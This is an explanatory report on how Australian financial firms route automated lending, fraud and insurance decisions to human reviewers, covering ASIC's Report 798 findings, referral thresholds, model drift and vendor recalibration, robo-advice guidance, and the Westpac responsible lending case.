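# Human review of automated financial decisions: what ASIC expects and how confidence thresholds send cases to people

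## Automated financial decisions and the points where a person can step in

An automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case, within rules that people set beforehand. Banks, insurers and lenders make such decisions about credit applications, card payments, insurance claims and requests for relief by customers who have fallen behind on a loan. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *What is ADM?* (2025) that companies have used simple forms of automated decision-making (ADM), such as loan approval on fixed criteria, for decades. Firms seldom automate everything, though. They send some cases to a person, and they differ in which cases they send, when they send them, and what the person can do.

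The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates these firms in Australia, and its remit covers companies, financial markets, financial services and consumer credit. It licenses financial services and credit businesses, and it can investigate them, seek civil penalties and ban individuals, according to ASIC's *Powers*. A firm that holds an Australian financial services licence or an Australian credit licence is called a licensee. The most relevant duties are general ones, such as the duty to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". They apply whatever technology a firm uses, according to ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024), a report on the use of AI at 23 licensees.

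### One loan application

ASIC sued Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, over its assessment of 261,987 home loans made between December 2011 and March 2015. ASIC lost, but Justice Perram described Westpac's system for assessing loans in some detail in the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)* (2019).

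The borrower filled in a form covering employment, income, monthly expenses, assets, debts and the property. If a Westpac home finance manager thought the application could proceed, the details went into a computer system that applied more than 200 rules to them. Some of the rules used a risk score, which is a model's estimate of the risk of default. Westpac had built one score from characteristics associated with default in its own loan book, and another from existing customers' recent repayment records. The judge suppressed part of this evidence because borrowers and brokers could have used it to manipulate the system.

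Other rules were plain arithmetic. Take an invented borrower who brings home $8,000 a month, declares living expenses of $5,800, pays $400 a month on a car and has a credit card with a $10,000 limit. Westpac's Serviceability Rule worked out whether such a borrower had money to spare:

*monthly surplus = discounted income − (assessed loan repayments + existing commitments + HEM benchmark + buffer)*

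The Household Expenditure Measure (HEM) is a published estimate of modest spending for a household of a given type and place. The bank assumed a cardholder would repay 2% of the balance or the limit each month, whichever was higher, so this borrower's existing commitments come to $600. Suppose the bank counts $7,800 of the income, puts the new repayments at $3,900 and the HEM at $2,900, and sets aside a buffer of $200. The borrower then has a surplus of $200 and passes.

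That sum uses the benchmark instead of the borrower's declared living expenses. A separate rule sent an application to a credit officer whenever declared living expenses exceeded 70% of verified monthly income. Here they come to 72.5%, so a credit officer will look at the file.

The system could conditionally approve an application, decline it, or refer it to a person. After a conditional approval, the bank still valued the property and verified the income. An officer who received a referral could consider factors that the formula left out. ASIC's barrister acknowledged at the trial that a borrower's assets might justify a loan that failed the Serviceability Rule.

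Lenders usually sort applications into three bands, which are approve, refer and decline. Creditsafe, which sells credit-checking software, describes the same bands in *What is the Credit Decisioning Process?*, where a credit analyst handles applications in the "gray area". The simplest version needs one risk score and two thresholds, which are the values at which the handling of a case changes. In a hypothetical example, a lender might approve applicants with an estimated chance of default below 3%, decline those above 10% and refer everyone in between. Moving the two thresholds further apart raises the review coverage (the share of cases that a person reviews) and lowers the automation rate (the share that no person reviews).

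Published automation rates are scarce and come from interested parties. FICO's *50,000 Monthly Accounts with Automated Credit Approvals*, marketing material for the company's lending software, reports "straight-through processing" rates of 90% for GXS Bank and 80% for Trust Bank. If the phrase means that no employee handled the application, people review one in ten applications at GXS and one in five at Trust.

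A case can also be referred when its score is outside the middle range. The hypothetical borrower above was referred to an officer because of a single ratio, and might have had an excellent risk score.

### Fraud alerts and insurance claims

To monitor for fraud, firms usually have a model estimate how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent and send the transaction to a person if the estimate passes a set threshold. ASIC found this arrangement among the 23 licensees. Transactions with low scores go through without review. The customer has not applied for anything and may not know about the assessment until a payment stalls, and the reviewer has far less time than a loan officer does.

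Handling an insurance claim takes several steps. Software may index the forms, photographs and invoices, sort claims by urgency or complexity, and suggest an outcome to claims staff. At the end of 2023, some insurers had automated, or were planning to automate, one component of the decision while people remained responsible for the whole decision. Software can affect a claim considerably without deciding it, for example by determining which claims reach an experienced assessor first.

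### Five forms of human involvement

ASIC asked the licensees in its review whether their models operated with a "human in the loop", and most said that most of their models did. But they used the phrase for different kinds of involvement. Some meant that a person made each decision using a model's output, and others that a person handled exceptions referred to them. The phrase also covered people who had helped to train the model or who tested it from time to time. This is too broad to be useful, so it helps to distinguish five arrangements by when the person acts and what the person has the power to change.

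| Form | When the person acts | Which cases the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Before the decision takes effect | All of them | The outcome |
| Referral of exceptions | Before the decision takes effect | Those that a rule or threshold selects | The outcome |
| Checking a sample | Afterwards | Those that the firm draws | Future practice, and sometimes the outcome |
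| Review at the customer's request | Usually afterwards | Those that customers contest | The outcome |
| Monitoring of the whole system | Continuously or at intervals | None individually; the person watches totals and trends | The system, including whether it runs at all |

From here on, human review means that a person considers an individual case and has the authority to change the outcome. Monitoring therefore does not count, though it may prevent more harm than human review. Checking a sample of cases counts only if the checker can reopen them.

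Suppose a lender declines 10,000 applications, 50 of them because of the same fault in its data. If an officer must approve every decline, all 50 applicants get a second look before the refusal goes out. If the lender relies on referral, they get one only if the fault triggers a referral rule, and a fault that leaves an application looking ordinary will not. If staff recheck a random 2% of declines afterwards, each of the 50 has only a 2% chance of a second look. But the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is nearly two in three (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), so an alert checker has a fair chance of finding the fault. Sampling is therefore better for finding faults than for protecting individual applicants, and the same is true of monitoring. One licensee in ASIC's review noticed in its weekly checks that a default model was producing unexpected scores, traced the cause, and looked for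 affected customers but found none.

Some Australian customers have a right to request a review, but they can use it only if they know there is a decision to contest. The General Insurance Code of Practice lets policyholders ask for a review of property claims after a catastrophe. Since July 2026, bodies covered by a Western Australian privacy statute have had to let people request human intervention in significant automated decisions. Both examples come from *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation paper by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator.

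### The officer who presses "accept"

Suppose a bank officer's screen shows an application number, the word "decline" and a button marked "accept", which the officer presses several hundred times a day. In terms of timing, the officer approves each case, because no refusal goes out until they act. The officer may also have full authority to refuse, and the bank can name someone who is accountable for every outcome.

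It is hard to call it human review when an officer sees only the system's recommendation. The officer has no reason to reject one recommendation rather than another, so any overrides would fall on good and bad ones alike. Nobody has considered the individual case, so the decision is effectively automated. The officer does provide a weak form of monitoring, because someone who sees forty declines in a row may suspect that the system has broken and may report it.

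The degree of control a person has over an automated decision depends on the arrangement. An officer who has the application file and time to read it is approving each case. If the officer has the file but needs a supervisor's signature for every override, the power to override is mostly a formality. The OAIC's consultation included a case in the middle of this range. Staff at a fictional aged-care agency use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether they are eligible, and the staff always make the final decision. They have more information than an officer who has only an override button, but it comes from the same program as the recommendation. The OAIC asked whether the chatbot's part was "substantially and directly related" to the decision, and suggested factors that might settle this, including how far staff rely on the output and how likely they are to override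 it.

From 10 December 2026, organisations under the federal Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make alone using personal information, and separately the kinds in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* therefore tells clients that having a person at the end of the process does not take a firm outside the rule. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), which announced the regulator's guidance material, describes the duty as covering programs that "make or inform" such decisions. The bank with the "accept" button must disclose either way, but it has to decide which of the two descriptions is true.

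### Who bears the mistakes

A model that looks for trouble can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is a case that the model flags although nothing is amiss, and a false negative is a case of real trouble that it lets through. (Some lenders count a good borrower as the "positive", which reverses the terms; here the positive is always the default or the fraud.)

In lending, a false positive is an applicant whom the model marks as a likely defaulter but who would have repaid. The error mostly harms the applicant, who gets a smaller loan or none. The lender forgoes some interest but rarely finds out, because it cannot observe whether a loan it did not make would have been repaid. A false negative is a borrower who gets the loan and then defaults. The lender loses money, but the borrower may be worse off. Under Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act, a loan is unsuitable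 if the borrower is likely to be unable to repay it, or able to repay only with "substantial hardship". The Act presumes such hardship if the borrower could repay only by selling the family home. A borrower who keeps up the repayments by going without necessities never defaults, so a lender that judges its model by the default rate will count that loan as a correct approval.

In fraud detection, a false positive is a genuine payment that the bank stops or an honest claim that the insurer holds up for investigation. The customer suffers the delay and embarrassment, and the firm pays for the investigation. A false negative is a fraud that succeeds. The customer, the firm or a merchant bears the loss, depending on the type of payment and the rules on reimbursement.

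Firms have a clearer view of errors that cost them money than of errors that harm customers. ASIC found that some licensees using identity-checking models developed overseas had identified the risk of missing a fraud, and sent customers who failed the check to a person, but had not considered that the models might wrongly fail some groups of Australians more often than others. Other licensees acknowledged that a model might be wrong but noted that the customer could contest the output or staff could override it. ASIC objected that a customer might instead abandon the transaction, perhaps without knowing that they could challenge the output or that AI was involved. The error would then go unreviewed and would not appear in complaint records.

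The three-band flow does not solve this problem by itself. A model might give an applicant a 40% chance of default at a lender that declines everyone above 10%. The score is far from any threshold, so no officer sees the file, even if the 40% rests on a mistyped income and the applicant could lose a home. The lender could instead refer cases by the system's confidence, meaning the estimated probability that its output is correct, but a system that accepts the mistyped figure may still be confident. Because staff time is limited, the lender has to decide which cases a person should review and on what grounds. It could give priority to cases where the system is unsure, where a mistake would do the most harm, or where the customer asks for a review.

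## What ASIC expects of human oversight

ASIC has set out its views on human oversight in a report, a regulatory guide, speeches and an annual list of enforcement priorities. None of these is law, and ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, described lawmaking as "a job for the parliament" in her August 2026 speech *Easier to deal with, harder to avoid*. How seriously a licensee has to take each document depends on its type.

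### What binds, what guides and what warns

The binding rules are in two statutes, the Corporations Act 2001 for financial services and the National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 for consumer credit. Both impose general duties on licensees that do not mention AI or human review. To win a penalty, ASIC has to persuade a court that a firm breached one of these duties. The court may read the law differently from ASIC, as Justice Perram did in the Westpac case.

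ASIC publishes regulatory guides to explain how it interprets the duties and what it would accept as compliance. Departing from a guide is not in itself a breach, but a firm that does so risks a court agreeing with ASIC's interpretation. Complaint handling is an exception, because a legislative instrument makes parts of ASIC's guide enforceable. Reports carry less weight than guides, since they mostly record what ASIC found at particular firms. In its 2024 report *Beware the gap* (Report 798), ASIC warned that its examples were "purely for illustration" and did not impose rules.

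ASIC uses speeches and enforcement priorities to announce its plans. A new priority makes an investigation more likely, but it doesn't make lawful conduct unlawful.

### Report 798, a snapshot from December 2023

Most of what ASIC has written about human oversight of AI is in Report 798, published in October 2024. ASIC asked 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice to list the ways they used AI, or planned to use it, that affected consumers directly or indirectly. As of December 2023, they had 624 use cases, a fifth of them still in development. ASIC defined AI broadly, to include ordinary statistical scoring as well as chatbots. It also read the licensees' policies, studied a selection of use cases at the firms that had many, and met with 12 licensees in June 2024.

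ASIC picked licensees it thought likely to be using AI, so the 23 firms do not represent the industry. The 624 use cases are also spread unevenly across those firms. Eleven licensees reported fewer than six each and three reported more than 100 each, so those three account for at least 303 of the total, or nearly half. When ASIC writes that "most" use cases had some feature, it may be describing the practices of a few firms. The review also left out back-office functions, trading, and models that firms use to comply with laws other regulators administer.

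A more serious limit is that ASIC examined documents and asked firms about their arrangements but did not test what happened to consumers. It uses the labels "better practice" and "poorer practice" to judge the process, and it has no figures on whether customers of the better-run firms received fewer wrong decisions.

Within those limits, ASIC found that firms were mostly cautious. They generally used AI to help staff make decisions or to save time, and most of the systems did not interact with customers directly. ASIC saw no lender or insurer in the sample using social media activity to judge applicants, though it knew of the practice from overseas and from research.

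This was already changing when ASIC looked. Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, made up 5% of the use cases in operation and 22% of those in development. Fourteen of the 23 licensees planned to use more AI, and 13 of those were improving their governance or planning to, but only one appeared to have improved it before expanding its use of AI. The findings are now three years old, and ASIC described them as point-in-time information that could change quickly. They remain a good guide to what ASIC considers adequate oversight, but they don't reliably show how much Australian firms automate today.

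### A final check, or limits set in advance

ASIC sorted the decisions it saw into two kinds. In a non-automated decision, the model produces an output and a person performs "a final check or verification". ASIC's examples were checking an applicant's income and expenses, and suggesting replies for customer service staff to send. In an automated decision, nobody intervenes, but the system works within criteria, thresholds and rules that people have set. One example is a minimum credit score applied alongside other rules, such as a serviceability test.

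ASIC also classed fraud models as automated, even though a person reviews any transaction that scores above a set threshold. This makes sense given how many transactions nobody reviews. If a bank processes a million payments in a day and 2,000 score above the threshold, staff decide what to do about those 2,000. The software lets the other 998,000 through by itself, and it also determines which of the million payments anyone reviews. People at the bank still control the system in that they chose the threshold and can change it.

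The threshold in this example applies to a risk score, so ASIC's description supports the general practice of referring cases above a threshold, but does not specifically support basing that threshold on the model's confidence.

ASIC grouped decisions by where in the process a person is involved. A bank officer who presses "accept" several hundred times a day performs a final check, so on a literal reading the bank's decisions would count as non-automated. ASIC dealt with the quality of the check separately, under the heading of meaningful human oversight.

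### When oversight is meaningful

ASIC did not give a general definition of meaningful oversight. It wrote that what counts "depends on the nature of the use case". Licensees that claimed a "human in the loop" meant anything from a person making each decision to a person who had helped train the model, and ASIC did not insist on either. It described, without criticism, some firms that had deliberately made a person responsible for each decision involving AI and had documented this. It also described firms that instead checked their models periodically for problems such as drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as customers or the economy come to differ from the model's training data.

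A flexible standard makes sense because some errors are more likely than others to be caught later. If software files a claimant's repair invoice under the wrong heading, the claims assessor will probably notice while working on the claim. If software refuses a loan, the refusal may be the last step, leaving nobody to notice a mistake. Requiring the same check in both cases would waste effort on the invoice or give too little to the loan. The drawback is that a firm can call almost any arrangement appropriate to its use case and may not learn that ASIC disagrees until an investigation begins.

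ASIC gave licensees questions to test themselves against, including whether they are clear about what human oversight they expect, whether they have a plan for a model that starts to produce unexpected outputs, and whether staff have "the skills and voice" to engage with decisions about AI. Voice matters for human review because a reviewer who can spot an error but gets into trouble for raising it is a weak safeguard.

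ASIC also asked who is accountable for each model and for AI overall, but a bank can name these people without having anyone review individual cases.

### The credit score that nobody could explain

The clearest failure in Report 798 involved a licensee that used a model to predict which applicants would default. The score was one input into the credit decision and could lead the licensee to refuse an applicant or lend less. About ten months after the model went live, a senior committee learned from an internal report that staff had developed it with "limited understanding" of the outside platform it ran on. The documentation was incomplete, and nobody could explain the variables in the scorecard or how they affected an applicant's score. ASIC says the licensee kept using the model for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one.

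ASIC cited this case as an example of insufficient human oversight, although the score never decided an application by itself. A credit officer may see a bad score for an applicant whose file looks sound. The score might reflect a missed repayment that the officer overlooked, a data error, or a variable unrelated to the applicant's ability to repay. Without an explanation, the officer can't tell whether to trust the score or ignore it, even with more time or authority.

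ASIC connected this kind of problem to licensees' duty to do "all things necessary" to provide their services efficiently, honestly and fairly. It told licensees to consider whether they can meet that duty if they cannot explain AI outcomes or decisions. It did not say that an unexplained model breaches the duty, and it accepted that a complex model is not inherently riskier than a simple one. A lender might defend a hard-to-interpret model by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly and monitored its results. The licensee in this case could not do that, because its own report recorded poor governance and little ability to monitor the model.

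Licensees must also have adequate human and technological resources. ASIC suggested they consider whether they have staff with the skills and experience to understand the AI and review what it produces. This is the general duty that most directly affects the size and training of a review team. If a lender's threshold refers 300 applications a day to officers who can properly read only 100, the lender could hire more officers, refer fewer cases or let the officers skim. If it lets them skim, it will struggle to argue that its resources are adequate, even if its threshold is conservative.

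Both statutes exempt most banks, insurers and other firms that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises from the duties on resources and risk management, because APRA applies its own standards. In a case against a large bank, ASIC would therefore need to rely mainly on the duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. The resources duty applies in full to lenders that APRA does not supervise.

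Licensees must not make false or misleading statements, and ASIC reminded them that this includes statements about their use of AI. The rule could also apply to claims about human review. If a lender promises applicants that "a specialist reviews every application", but the specialist only presses "accept", a court might well find the promise misleading. This is so even though no law required the lender to have a specialist.

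### When the scores move

Report 798 contrasts two licensees, Licensee A and Licensee B, whose credit-default models changed unexpectedly. Licensee B noticed strange scores in its weekly checks, traced the cause and looked for affected customers. Licensee A ran its model on an outside vendor's platform, and the vendor recalibrated the scores, adjusting how they corresponded to actual risk. Licensee A recorded that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change.

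A recalibration can change who gets human review without anybody at the lender deciding to change it. Take the hypothetical lender that approves applicants below a 3% chance of default, declines those above 10% and refers the rest. Suppose its vendor's update lowers every estimate by a fifth:

| Estimate before the update | Outcome before | Estimate after the update | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|
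| 3.5% | An officer reviews the file | 2.8% | Automatic approval |
| 6% | An officer reviews the file | 4.8% | An officer reviews the file |
| 12% | Automatic refusal | 9.6% | An officer reviews the file |

The lender chose its thresholds for the old estimates. The new ones may well be more accurate, but its officers now see a different set of people, and the lender will not know this unless it tests the update.

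ASIC also criticised some licensees for responding to a shift in a model's outputs by moving the threshold until the outputs were back within the firm's risk appetite, without finding out what had caused the shift or whether it had affected customers. Suppose a lender normally declines 100 of every 1,000 applicants. A faulty data feed then inflates the risk scores of everyone paid through one payroll company, and declines rise to 140. If the lender raises its decline threshold until declines fall back to 100, it will still refuse some people with inflated scores, and it will start accepting some applicants whose high scores were correct. Its weekly report will also look normal again, so nobody will see the rise in declines that would have led them to the faulty feed.

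Moving a threshold can be the right response. If unemployment rises and more borrowers default, a lender may need to refer or decline more applicants. ASIC complained that these firms did not know whether they were facing this kind of change. It preferred root cause analysis, including a test for effects on consumers.

In another of ASIC's cases, the licensee recognised that a model was underestimating the risk of a particular group of customers and changed the model's settings, which raised the prices it offered them. Later assessments suggested that some of those customers might qualify for a lower price. The licensee acknowledged this but kept using the adjusted model's outputs. ASIC saw no evidence that the licensee had considered the effect on those customers in light of its duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. Human review might have been useful here, because the licensee could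 have identified any customers for whom the model and the later assessments disagreed and referred their cases to a reviewer.

These examples fall under the duty to have adequate risk management systems, where that duty applies. ASIC told licensees to consider how AI changes their risks and whether their existing framework still covers them. About half of the 23 had updated their policies or procedures specifically for AI. Most monitored their models, but a few that had only recently adopted AI tested them before and during launch, then waited for something to trigger a review. ASIC preferred reviews at regular intervals. The payroll fault would not trigger a review unless someone had set up an alert for it. Many firms also measured their models only against business targets, so a model could meet a target for low defaults while refusing too many sound borrowers.

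### Models from outside vendors

Licensees remain responsible for functions they outsource. Third parties developed the models in 30% of the use cases ASIC reviewed. Thirteen of the 23 licensees relied on outside developers for at least half of their models, and four relied on them for all. One licensee could not identify the techniques behind some of its models, and told ASIC that vendors were reluctant to give details because of intellectual property concerns.

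The licensee still has to answer for the decision, even if the vendor's reluctance is commercially reasonable. The licensee's officer has to face the customer with a score and no explanation of how the vendor arrived at it. ASIC contrasted this firm with another that held outside models to the same principles as its own. The second firm required the supplier to prove that the model had been independently validated, did its own validation before using it, and set up a process for the supplier to notify it of changes.

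Notice of a change is only useful if the licensee can act on it. Licensee A evidently knew about its vendor's recalibration but did not have time to test it properly. A contract that gave it a few weeks' warning, or let it keep running the old version while it tested the new one, would have helped more than notice alone.

### Digital advice

ASIC has given more concrete guidance on the narrower subject of digital advice, often called robo-advice, in which an algorithm recommends financial products to retail clients with no human adviser directly involved. Under Regulatory Guide 255, first issued in 2016, the provider should document the algorithm's design, test it before launch and regularly afterwards, and keep records that let it reconstruct any changes. If it finds an error that is likely to cause clients a loss or break the law, it should be able to suspend the service.

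Under the guide, someone in the business should understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithm, though that person need not be able to read the code. The provider also needs people competent to review the algorithm's advice, so that it can supervise the algorithm through timely checks of that advice.

ASIC does not require an adviser to approve each recommendation before the client sees it, which would defeat the purpose of digital advice. Checking a sample suits robo-advice fairly well because two clients who enter the same answers get the same recommendation. One bad recommendation in the sample may therefore lead the reviewer to a faulty rule that has produced bad advice for hundreds of people.

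Regulatory Guide 255 does not govern credit decisions or insurance claims, but a lender could use its method, particularly the power to suspend. If the firm with the unexplained credit score had been prepared to switch the model off and send applications to officers, it would not have needed to keep using the model for months after its own staff had condemned it.

### The 2026–27 plan and a new review of banks

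ASIC released its 2026–27 Corporate Plan in August 2026. *ASIC tightens AI watch, speeds up licensing* (Martin, 2026) reported that the plan promised faster licensing, less red tape and tougher scrutiny of AI. But in the speech launching the plan, Court listed five strategic priorities without naming AI, and said elsewhere that ASIC would work with the government to make sure AI serves Australians' interests. In its media release on the plan, ASIC said its consumer protection work would concentrate on harm that spreads fast or does long-term damage, and named scams, debt collection and insurance claims among the subjects. Firms use automation in all of these areas.

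Court also promised that ASIC would send firms 15% fewer notices for its thematic reviews, which examine one issue across an industry. ASIC gathered the material for Report 798 through notices to licensees, and some licensees needed extra time to work out where they were using AI. If ASIC sends fewer notices, it will have to choose what it reviews more carefully.

It has chosen AI in banking as one of them. According to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*, from September 2026, the regulator will concentrate on emerging uses. Report 798 did not test the effect on customers. If ASIC measures that effect this time, it may be able to say which forms of human involvement reduce harm, instead of which ones look well organised.

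### The 2027 enforcement priorities

In November 2026 ASIC announced nine enforcement priorities for 2027 in media release 26-286MR. One is "Consumer harm arising from poorly implemented technologies, including AI and automated systems". None of its ten priorities for 2026 mentioned technology.

Martin (2026), in *Regulator puts bank cost-of-living misconduct atop 2027 priorities*, reported that ASIC is concerned about systems that make inappropriate decisions and systems that block customers from getting help. A chatbot that keeps sending a customer back to the same menu blocks help without deciding anything about the customer. A reviewer therefore has no wrong decision to correct, and a firm that monitors only the accuracy of its decisions will not find the problem.

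Court said, in Martin's paraphrase, that human review matters most when customers are making a complaint, responding to a scam or seeking financial assistance. Court added that the responsibility is not new, even though the technology may be.

This is the closest ASIC has come to ranking cases for human review, and it ranks them by the customer's situation. Someone who has just sent money to a scammer needs help within hours. Someone who asks for hardship relief may be about to miss a mortgage payment. Someone who complains has often already been through the automated process and believes it failed. None of this depends on the system's confidence in its output, so a person should handle some hardship requests even when that confidence is high.

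In 2023, firms were already using or developing AI for each of these situations. ASIC recorded systems for sorting incoming complaints, finding customers who might be susceptible to scams, and searching conversations for signs of hardship that staff had missed. Such software can alert staff to customers they would not otherwise have known to call. It can also keep customers from reaching a person, for example by sorting a complaint about a frozen account into a queue that nobody reads until Monday. At the time, none of the 23 licensees appeared to have specific arrangements for customers to contest the output of an AI system, though some pointed to their ordinary complaints process.

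Fraud causes problems for staff as well as customers. *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have 'chilling effect' on consumers* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reported Court's warning to ASIC's annual forum that AI was amplifying scams. Brendan Thomas, head of Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, said criminals were using AI to invent identities and forge documents, including in mortgage fraud. In 2024, ASIC gave income verification as one example of a decision with a final human check. If a payslip is well forged, the officer checking it may be no better placed than the software to detect the forgery, and the check is useful only if the officer can contact the employer or consult another record.

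It is too early to know how ASIC will enforce the new priority. On 27 November Court told a parliamentary committee about recent cases, and none of those Martin describes is about an AI model. In one, ASIC alleges that Commonwealth Bank overcharged business customers for years despite their complaints and an internal audit that had flagged the problem nearly a decade earlier. A lender that keeps using a credit-scoring model after its own staff have reported that nobody can explain it would leave similar documents for ASIC to find.

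### No set threshold and no duty to check everything

Report 798, the list of priorities for 2027 and Court's August speech set no numerical threshold for sending a case to a person, such as a minimum confidence level. They also set no minimum share of cases that people must review and no maximum automation rate, and none of them requires a person to review every case.

In Report 798, ASIC described automated decisions within human-set thresholds as part of a pattern of mostly cautious use. Firms had chosen these thresholds themselves. ASIC wrote that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach". A licensee's obligations depend on the nature, scale and complexity of its business, and on how good its existing risk management is.

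If ASIC required staff to review, say, one decline in ten, firms would know what to budget for and ASIC could check compliance from a spreadsheet. But a lender could meet the target by having an officer press "accept" on every tenth refusal, and could choose the easiest refusals to review. One in ten would also be far too high for a system that sorts invoices and perhaps too low for one that rejects hardship requests.

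Because ASIC doesn't set a threshold, a licensee has to be able to defend the one it picks. A lender that refers applications scoring between 3% and 10% should be able to say why it chose those figures, what happens to applicants on either side of them, and when it last checked that the scores still mean what they did. It should also give customers a way to reach a person regardless of their score. Lenders have further obligations under responsible lending law, which is more specific than the general duties about what they must find out before they lend.

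## Whether Australian credit law requires a person to assess a loan

The responsible lending provisions of the National Consumer Credit Protection Act require the licensee to assess a loan, but do not require a person to do it. A licensee is usually a company, which can act through its staff or its software. In the main case on these provisions, the courts found no breach in 261,987 home loans that Westpac's system had conditionally approved and no credit officer had assessed. ASIC disputed what information the system had to use, but did not argue that an officer had to assess the loans.

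### Inquiries, verification and assessment

Before lending, a lender must make reasonable inquiries about what the consumer wants from the loan and about the consumer's finances, and take reasonable steps to verify the finances. It must then assess whether the loan will be unsuitable. A loan is unsuitable if the consumer could not repay it without substantial hardship, or if it would not meet the consumer's requirements and objectives. The inquiries and the assessment must be recent, which for a home loan means within 120 days before the contract.

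These duties are in sections 128 to 131 of the Act. Section 133 separately prohibits the lender from entering an unsuitable contract. A lender can therefore assess a loan and still break the law if the loan is unsuitable.

A lender has to assess a loan only if it enters the contract. This is stated in a note to section 129 as it stood in March 2013, which the Federal Court of Australia set out in its 2019 judgment. Parliament wrote these provisions to keep people out of bad loans, and they give an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses no right to an assessment or to have an officer look at the file.

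Borrowers who get a loan can ask for a free written copy of the assessment for up to seven years afterwards. A lender that automates the assessment therefore needs a system that produces a record the lender can give them.

### Regulatory Guide 209

ASIC explains how it interprets these duties in Regulatory Guide 209, *Credit licensing* (2019). The guide is "technology neutral", and a lender can meet its obligations online or face to face, though it may need to adjust its processes.

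The guide is stricter about how much a lender should find out. ASIC expects more inquiries where a mistake would hurt the consumer more, and lists "red flags" such as a regularly overdrawn savings account, unpaid utility bills, or little or no income left after the new repayments. In one of its examples, Chanthavy applies for a $20,000 car loan with a good credit score and credit history. But the lender decides it needs more information because two of her three credit cards are near their limits, she has been paying only the minimum, and she has recently taken on several "buy now, pay later" debts.

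A lender could program most of these red flags as referral rules. It could also have the software ask Chanthavy for more bank statements without involving an officer. But ASIC does not accept that a good credit score is enough on its own, because a lender's own risk policies "will not necessarily meet the standards in the legislation".

### Which loans went to a credit officer

Besides the 70% rule for declared living expenses, Westpac's Serviceability Rule could send an application to a credit officer. It referred applicants who needed mortgage insurance if they had any monthly shortfall. If the property was good enough security without insurance, it referred them only if the shortfall exceeded $400.

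The dispute was mostly about Westpac's calculation of the monthly surplus, which used the Household Expenditure Measure benchmark instead of the borrower's declared living expenses. The invented borrower from earlier brings home $8,000 a month and has a $200 surplus when the bank uses a benchmark of $2,900. Suppose this borrower declares living expenses of $4,000. That is half of the borrower's income, so the 70% rule does not apply, and the system conditionally approves the loan. If Westpac had used the $4,000 in its calculation, it would have found a $900 shortfall and referred the application.

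The parties agreed on how often this had happened, and Justice Perram set out the numbers in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities & Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2018):

| Declared living expenses | Effect of using them instead of the benchmark | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Below the benchmark | A larger surplus, so no extra referrals | 211,937 |
| Above the benchmark | No change in the result | 45,009 |
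| Above the benchmark | Referral to a credit officer | 5,041 |
| Total | | 261,987 |

The benchmark was therefore the more cautious figure for about 80% of the loans. The judge wondered whether Westpac's customers were unusually frugal or were understating their spending. If they were understating it, an officer who relied on the form would have used worse figures than the software did.

ASIC also objected to how Westpac assessed 154,351 loans that began with an interest-only period. The bank calculated repayments as if the borrower would pay off principal from the first day. ASIC's *Westpac admits to breaching responsible lending obligations when providing home loans* (2018) gives the example of a $500,000 loan over 30 years at 5.24%, with ten years of interest only. Westpac calculated a repayment of $2,758 a month, but the borrower would have to repay $3,366 a month after the interest-only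 period ended.

### The settlement that the judge refused

ASIC sued Westpac in March 2017. In September 2018 the two sides announced a settlement under which Westpac would pay $35 million. Westpac (2018) accepted that about 10,500 loans should have gone to a credit officer, but did not admit that any of them was unsuitable. Bright Law's *Case note update* gives the exact figure in the agreed facts as 10,877. *Westpac responsible lending case* (Beatty, 2018) lists three groups that add up to this figure: 5,041 loans affected by the expenses issue, 5,395 by the interest-only issue and 441 by both.

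Justice Perram refused to approve the deal, writing, "I will not declare conduct which is not unlawful to be unlawful." Section 128 prohibits entering a credit contract without a proper assessment, but the parties' draft declaration described only Westpac's use of the benchmark and did not identify any contract.

The Federal Court of Australia judgment attributes the vague drafting to a disagreement that the parties had left unresolved. ASIC thought every loan assessed without the declared expenses broke the law, a total of 261,987 contraventions. Westpac thought the expenses mattered only where they would rationally have affected the outcome, which reduced the total to 5,041. No one had told the judge why Westpac preferred the benchmark, what officers would have done with the 5,041 applications, or whether any of those loans had harmed the borrower. He could not tell whether the proposed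 penalty of $35 million was too high or too low.

### The trial and the appeal

The case went to trial in May 2019. ASIC had named several loans as unsuitable but dropped those allegations the day before the hearing. Heather Green, a risk manager at Westpac, testified that credit officers would have approved all of them. The judge accepted her testimony, but it covered only the loans ASIC had picked out, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of others that might have been referred.

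ASIC lost for three reasons. First, Westpac had in fact taken declared expenses into account, through the 70% rule. Second, the Act did not require Westpac to do so. A borrower who eats Wagyu beef every day can switch to cheaper food to pay the mortgage, so current spending does not by itself show what the borrower can afford. Justice Perram wrote in the Federal Court of Australia judgment that a "credit provider may do what it wants in the assessment process", so long as it does not make unsuitable loans. Third, even a defective assessment was an assessment, so Westpac would not have breached section 128 anyway.

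The Federal Court of Australia dismissed ASIC's appeal by two judges to one in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020). Justice Gleeson, in the majority, held that the Act lets the lender decide how to use the information it gathers, provided it "in fact assesses" whether the loan is unsuitable for the particular consumer. In her view, Westpac had done so because its calculation used the borrower's own income, debts and proposed repayments, along with a benchmark matched to the household. Justice Lee added that a provision carrying a penalty should state clearly what lenders must do, and this one did not specify which information to use.

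The majority gave lenders slightly less room than the trial judge had. Justice Gleeson rejected the trial judge's third reason and held that a lender breaches section 128 if its assessment does not meet the requirements of section 129. A bank would therefore breach section 128 if its software never addressed hardship or ability to repay, even if it called the output an assessment. So would a bank whose officers approved loans that neither they nor the software had assessed.

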